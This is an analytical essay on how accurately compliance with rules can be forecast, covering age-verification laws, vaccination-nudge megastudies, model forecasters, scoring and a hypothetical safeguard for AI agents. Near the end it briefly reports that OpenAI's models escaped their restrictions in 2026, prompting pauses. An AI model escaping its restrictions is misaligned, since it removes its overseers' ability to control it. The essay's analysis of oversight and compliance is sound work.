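Many people nevertheless looked for a way around the age checks. A virtual private network, or VPN, makes a user appear to be in another country, where the checks don't apply. Ofcom, the British regulator, estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the rules took effect to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November. Adults who dislike handing over identity documents probably account for much of the increase, so it doesn't measure how many children got past the checks. Some VPN users may have supported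 the law, since it protects children in general while the burden of the checks falls on the individual user.

Pornhub, which introduced the checks, said its British traffic had fallen by 77% by October. Ofcom estimated that visits to all pornography sites fell by about a third. Some of Pornhub's former visitors must have moved to other sites, including ones that ignored the law, while others hid their location with a VPN and disappeared from the British figures. A regulator that measured only compliant sites would overestimate how much the law had changed people's behaviour.

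Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media companies to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law allows fines of up to A$49.5 million for companies but none for children or their parents. In January 2026 the government said platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

That number shows that the companies acted quickly under the threat of a large fine, but it is much weaker evidence of how children behaved. Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or unused. A child who loses an account can open another with a false birth date, borrow an older sibling's, or watch videos without logging in. Researchers have to ask children whether they still use social media as well as count closed accounts, and a child who has broken the rule has some reason to deny it.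 An age limit for AI chatbots would be just as hard to measure, because a child may be able to use a parent's account.

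## How accurate compliance forecasts are, and a worked example

Researchers often test forecasts of behaviour by asking people to predict the result of an experiment before they see it. Most of these experiments tested small encouragements, such as text messages reminding people to get vaccinated. Forecasters usually expected the encouragements to work much better than they did.

### Predicting which reminders would work

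The largest tests are megastudies, which Duckworth and Milkman define in *A guide to megastudies* (2022) as field experiments that test many treatments at once on one large sample, using the same objective measure of success. In an early one, *A megastudy of text-based nudges encouraging patients to get vaccinated* (2021), 19 different text messages raised flu vaccination by an average of 5% among 47,306 patients with upcoming doctor's appointments.

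Twenty-eight teams of scientists designed 22 text-message reminders for the autumn of 2020, and Walmart's pharmacies sent them to patients at random. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* reports that the texts raised flu vaccination by 2.0 percentage points over three months, a relative increase of 6.8%. The most effective reminder told patients twice, three days apart, that a vaccine was "waiting for you". Neither experts nor lay people had expected it to be the most effective.

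*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* reports a larger experiment, which Milkman, Ellis and colleagues ran on 3.66 million CVS Pharmacy patients in November 2022. Seven groups got different reminders about a COVID-19 booster, and an eighth got a reminder with a free return trip to the pharmacy. The researchers later showed the messages to 199 members of the public and 163 behavioural scientists with PhDs. They gave both groups the booster rate among patients who got no message (5.3%, later corrected to 5.1%) and asked them to predict the rate for each message.

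| Share of patients with a booster within 30 days | Reminder only | Reminder and free ride |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, public | 17.5% | 25.4% |
| Median forecast, behavioural scientists | 8.7% | 11.9% |
| Actual result | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The scientists overestimated the effect of every message by a factor of 2 to 7, and the public by a factor of 6 to 21. Neither group ranked the messages well. The correlation between forecast and actual effects was 0.24 for the scientists and −0.01 for the public. The messages were hard to rank, though, because the best outperformed the worst by only 0.26 percentage points.

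Both groups expected the free ride to work best, but it added nothing, probably because these patients had all been vaccinated before and could already get to a pharmacy. Many AI governance plans are based on a similar assumption, that people will adopt a measure once someone removes its cost.

Milkman and colleagues suggest that the forecasters neglected how few people were getting boosters at all. A reminder can add three or four percentage points where a quarter of people would get vaccinated anyway, but it can hardly add that much where only one in 20 would. This can't be the whole explanation, because experts also forecast about twice the true effect in the Walmart experiment, where the reported figures imply that about 29% of patients got a flu shot without a text.

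### Experts against a forecast of no effect

Bowen (2022), in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, compared the predictions of 640 behavioural scientists in five studies with those of simple rules, such as assuming that an intervention has no effect. The table shows the three studies that used this no-effect rule to predict how well encouragement works. Nudge units are teams that help governments change behaviour with small adjustments, such as rewording a letter.

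| What the experiments tested | Average forecast | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| 53 ways to get gym members to exercise | 2.5 extra visits a week | One extra visit every six weeks |
| 22 flu vaccination texts at Walmart | 4.5 more people vaccinated per 100 | 2.1 |
| 126 trials by two American nudge units | 4.98 points more uptake | 1.61 points |

The forecast of no effect beat the scientists in all three, even though the interventions did have effects, because Bowen squared each error, which makes large misses count heavily. If the true effect was 1.61 points, an expert who forecast 4.98 would have a squared error of 11.4, while someone who forecast zero would have 2.6. Halving the expert's forecast to 2.49 would have cut the squared error to 0.8. A forecaster can therefore use expert opinion about encouragement, but should first shrink it by at least half.

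Experience did not clearly make forecasts more accurate. Scientists who had run more than five nudge trials still overestimated the effects by 2.2 points, and the gap between them and novices could have been due to chance.

Economists did somewhat better at predicting how people respond to pay. DellaVigna and Pope had people press two keys alternately for ten minutes under 18 different conditions. They showed 213 academic economists the results for no payment, a low rate and a high rate, and asked them to predict the other 15. Bowen reports that straight lines drawn between the three known results predicted about as well as the economists did. Here too, the economists overestimated the effect of psychology. They expected a two-week delay in payment to reduce effort by 71 points out of about 2,000, but it reduced effort by only 25.

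These comparisons somewhat understate how accurate experts are as a group, because Bowen scored forecasters one at a time, and averaging many forecasts partly cancels random errors. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, studied 100 projects on a platform where people predict research results, with 53,298 forecasts and known results for 66 projects. Forecasters overestimated effects here too, but the average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Expertise in the field did not improve accuracy, and more confident people did worse, but some people were consistently good across studies. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking the forecasts and giving more weight to those people.

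Predictions about broader social change have been poor. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that social scientists weren't much better than lay people at predicting the pandemic's effects on society.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns gentle encouragement. Duckworth and Milkman point out that researchers can randomly assign messages and small incentives much more easily than laws. Shrinking a forecast towards zero would have worked badly for GitHub's login requirement, since nearly 95% of the affected contributors enrolled. Nobody has tested experts' forecasts about mandates in a comparable way.

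### Language models as forecasters

Asking an AI model for a forecast is far cheaper than recruiting 200 scientists. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the results. She used only papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended, and the models could not search the web. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers.

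On the newest papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or less than three percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Predicting the average result of the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error was about half that of always predicting zero, the rule that had beaten the behavioural scientists. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly good, and their forecasts were better for studies with longer plans.

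*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse forecasts for two COVID-19 vaccination trials, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Models simulated the participants one by one and predicted whether each would get vaccinated. Without data from the trial itself, the predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. In the held-out test data from Sweden, cash payments raised vaccination by 4.7 points. Four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

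The two results are compatible. Batistoni and colleagues used GPT-4o and four open-weight models, all much weaker than Astra, and had them simulate people instead of asking them directly for the effect. Vivalt tested forecasts of how much an intervention changes an outcome, whereas a compliance forecast also needs the starting level. A forecaster should probably ask a strong model directly, but check any uptake rate it gives against real data.

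A pilot supplies that level. After the models were trained on a fifth of each trial's data, their predicted vaccination rates came within sampling error of the real ones. But they predicted the effects of the interventions no better than the pilot's figures or a guess of zero effect. In the Swedish trial, answers to four questions about attitudes to vaccines improved the precision of the estimates nearly as much as the best model did.

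The Ghanaian trial shows how a pilot can mislead. Villagers tended to behave like their neighbours, and the pilot had only ten or eleven villages for each treatment. In the pilot, the larger cash payment appeared to lower vaccination by 6.9 points, but in the rest of the trial it raised vaccination by 11.2 points. People in the same company also share managers and habits. A pilot of an AI safeguard with 5,000 employees at ten companies therefore provides much closer to ten independent observations than to 5,000.

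### What people say they will do

Surveys are the other cheap source of forecasts. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) cites an analysis of 422 studies in which the correlation between people's intentions and their later behaviour was 0.53. That is a strong correlation for psychology, but it means intentions account for only about 28% of the variation in behaviour.

Changing people's intentions has an even weaker effect on what they do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that had strengthened intentions. A change of 0.66 standard deviations in intention led to a change of 0.36 standard deviations in behaviour. A campaign that makes many more employees say they will check an AI agent's work should therefore produce a smaller rise in checking.

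Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who mean to act and don't. *How big is the physical activity intention-behaviour gap?* put the gap at 48% for exercise at the level that health guidelines recommend. By contrast, more people got vaccinated against COVID-19 than had intended to, probably because vaccination needed only one appointment and governments pressed people to make it. A workplace safeguard that staff must use every day seems more like exercise, which takes repeated effort.

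According to Sheeran and Webb, the best sign that people will act is that their intention stays the same over time. People are also more likely to follow through when the action is easy and when the intention comes from their own beliefs rather than social pressure. Forgetting can get in the way even after a very short delay. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young adults forgot to do something they had intended to do only five seconds earlier, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided. Because stable intentions are the best sign of action, a forecaster should survey the same people twice, some months apart, and count only those who say yes both times as likely to comply.

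### Scoring forecasts about AI companies

Nobody seems to have published a comparable record of scored forecasts about whether companies or governments will follow AI rules. Existing predictions are often too vague to score. For example, whether Karnofsky's forecast about significant unilateral pauses was right depends on whether a pause of eleven days or six weeks counts as significant, and on what caused the pauses of 2026.

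The Seoul commitments can illustrate how forecasts would be scored, because it is clear whether a company has published a safety framework. Twelve of the 20 signatories had done so by December 2025. The Brier score is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

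| Forecast for each signatory | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every company | 0.36 |
| 50% for every company | 0.25 |
| 60% for every company | 0.24 |
| 82% for American companies, 33% for the others | 0.18 |

A forecaster who assumed that companies would keep their promises would have done worse than one who tossed a coin. The last two forecasts use rates that nobody knew in advance, so they show the best a forecaster could have done with that information. Even forecasting the exact overall rate does only slightly better than forecasting 50%, and knowing something about each company helps much more.

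### A forecast for an imaginary safeguard

Suppose someone releases a free program that checks the payments and file deletions an AI agent attempts, and sends suspicious ones to an employee to approve or refuse. An industry code asks organisations that use agents to install it. The rates below are illustrative. They follow the five steps from a measure to its effect:

1. The code covers 90% of the organisations that use agents.
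2. Of those, 80% know about it.
3. Of those, 60% install the program.
4. Of those, 70% have staff who read the alerts before deciding.
5. Of those, 90% are still doing so a year later.

The share of organisations that the program effectively protects is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 27%. Each rate is at least 60%, yet nearly three-quarters of the organisations are not effectively protected. The table shows the effect of changing one rate at a time.

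| Step | Starting rate | Result if 10 points lower | Result if 10 points higher | Result if 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 90% | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| Awareness | 80% | 24% | 31% | 34% |
| Adoption | 60% | 23% | 32% | 45% |
| Proper use | 70% | 23% | 31% | 39% |
| Persistence | 90% | 24% | 30% | 30% |

Adding ten points helps most at the weakest step, adoption. But even if every organisation that knew about the program installed it, fewer than half would have effective protection.

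Small errors in the rates also compound. If a forecaster overestimates each of the five rates by a tenth of its value, the result is 61% too high, because 1.1⁵ is about 1.61. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because people consistently overestimate the effects of interventions. If all five rates were ten points lower, the result would be 13%, and if all were ten points higher, it would be 50%. A forecaster should publish a range like this along with the 27%.

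Changing one rate at a time can also mislead, because a policy usually changes several. Suppose the code becomes compulsory and adoption rises to 95%, but some of the new adopters install the program only because they have to, and their staff approve everything. If proper use falls from 70% to 40%, the result is 25%, slightly worse than under the voluntary code, although a regulator would see adoption rise by more than half. If a software supplier instead switches the program on for all its customers, awareness no longer matters. If 90% keep it on and the other rates stay the same, the result is 51%, or 36% if only half of them read the alerts.

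### Twenty developers under shared pressure

If one careless developer could cause a catastrophe, the forecast has to estimate the chance that all developers comply. With 20 developers, each independently 95% likely to comply, that chance is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. To raise it to 90%, each would have to be about 99.5% likely to comply.

Pressures that developers share, such as competition for the same customers, change that figure. Suppose each developer is 99% likely to comply in nine years out of ten, but only 59% likely in the tenth because of a race for market share. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 20 comply in a given year rises to about 74%.

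In a race year, however, about eight developers would break the rule at once. The chance of eight or more failures in a year is about 6% with the shared pressure, compared with about one in 350,000 if the developers' choices were independent. The shared pressure makes the average year safer if a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, and far more dangerous if society can cope with one careless developer but not with eight.

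In the limiting case, all 20 developers always make the same choice, so they all comply 95% of the time and all fail 5% of the time. If each developer is 95% likely to comply and pressures push them the same way, the chance that all 20 comply must lie between 36% and 95%. So a forecaster who knows only the average rate knows very little about the chance that everyone complies. Knowing what a race year looks like and how often one comes would help more.

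### Whether the pandemic is a fair comparison

The choice of reference class can matter more than any of this arithmetic. In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, argued from the COVID-19 pandemic that unless institutions improve, we should not expect a slow takeoff to go well by default. In a slow takeoff, AI transforms the economy over years instead of days or months. Many people think this would be safer because societies could learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argued that governments had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them. They had seen SARS and had clear warnings by February, yet articles still compared the disease to flu in March.

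Readers disputed the comparison on several points. One argued that most institutions acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough if there are years of warning about AI. He also thought the pandemic had brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, whereas the causes of AI misbehaviour would change little as systems improved. Another reader replied that governments had failed at simple, familiar tasks, such as approving tests quickly. The critic accepted this, which weakened his point about new problems but not his point about time.

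A third reader thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff. The virus appeared suddenly, the reader argued, whereas everyone would see AI gradually doing more work. Krakovna answered that experts had warned of a pandemic for years, and that people can see a household robot every day without concluding that a much more powerful system is dangerous. She said she wasn't very confident in the analogy overall.

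Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, made a harsher argument in 2022. He said that restricting gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, should be much easier than restricting AI, because it is often publicly funded and has no big industry behind it. The pandemic was, in his view, an enormous warning, with millions of deaths and trillions of dollars in losses, yet campaigners who tried hard to get governments to act had achieved "approximately nothing". He concluded that a warning from AI would probably not lead governments to do something harder.

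Soares's critics mostly disputed the last premise and the step to the conclusion. One asked for a list of the campaigns that had failed, and another said major reforms usually take six to ten years. Others pointed out that governments sometimes respond well to threats, as with the Y2K bug, asteroid tracking and the American programme to secure Soviet weapons. A defender replied that AI is a harder problem than any of those.

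One reader asked whether Soares would change his mind if governments restricted gain-of-function research within a year. Governments did not do so in that time, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered a suspension of federal funding for the most dangerous kinds. The forecast of "approximately nothing" was therefore too pessimistic, although five years would be a long delay if the danger were AI. Another reader suggested that a warning might change what companies do even if policy stayed the same. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026, both after its models had escaped their restrictions, support that suggestion, though only for changes lasting a few weeks.

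Krakovna and Soares were mainly discussing governments, and for governments the pandemic is a reasonable reference class. AI developers differ from the public that had to follow pandemic rules in four ways that matter to a forecast:

- There are few of them. A regulator can contact all 20, so coverage and awareness should be close to 100%. But averages hide less, and one company's decision can change the result.
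- They employ experts, who understand the rules and can use a safeguard properly. Experts are also better at finding a reading of a rule that suits their employer, as OpenAI did with its rule on autonomy.
- They are rivals. A household that stayed at home did not lose its customers to a neighbour who went out. A developer might, which lowers adoption and makes several developers likely to give up at once.
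- Their rules change quickly, often because they write the rules themselves. A forecaster has to decide whether a company complies if it follows the current version or only if it follows the one it first promised.

These differences partly cancel. Suppose the actors in the imaginary forecast are a few expert developers, so coverage and awareness are 100%, but rivalry cuts persistence to 60%. With adoption and proper use unchanged, the result is 25%, almost the same as the 27% for ordinary organisations. But publicity would help only the ordinary organisations, while the developers would need some assurance that their rivals were keeping the safeguard too.
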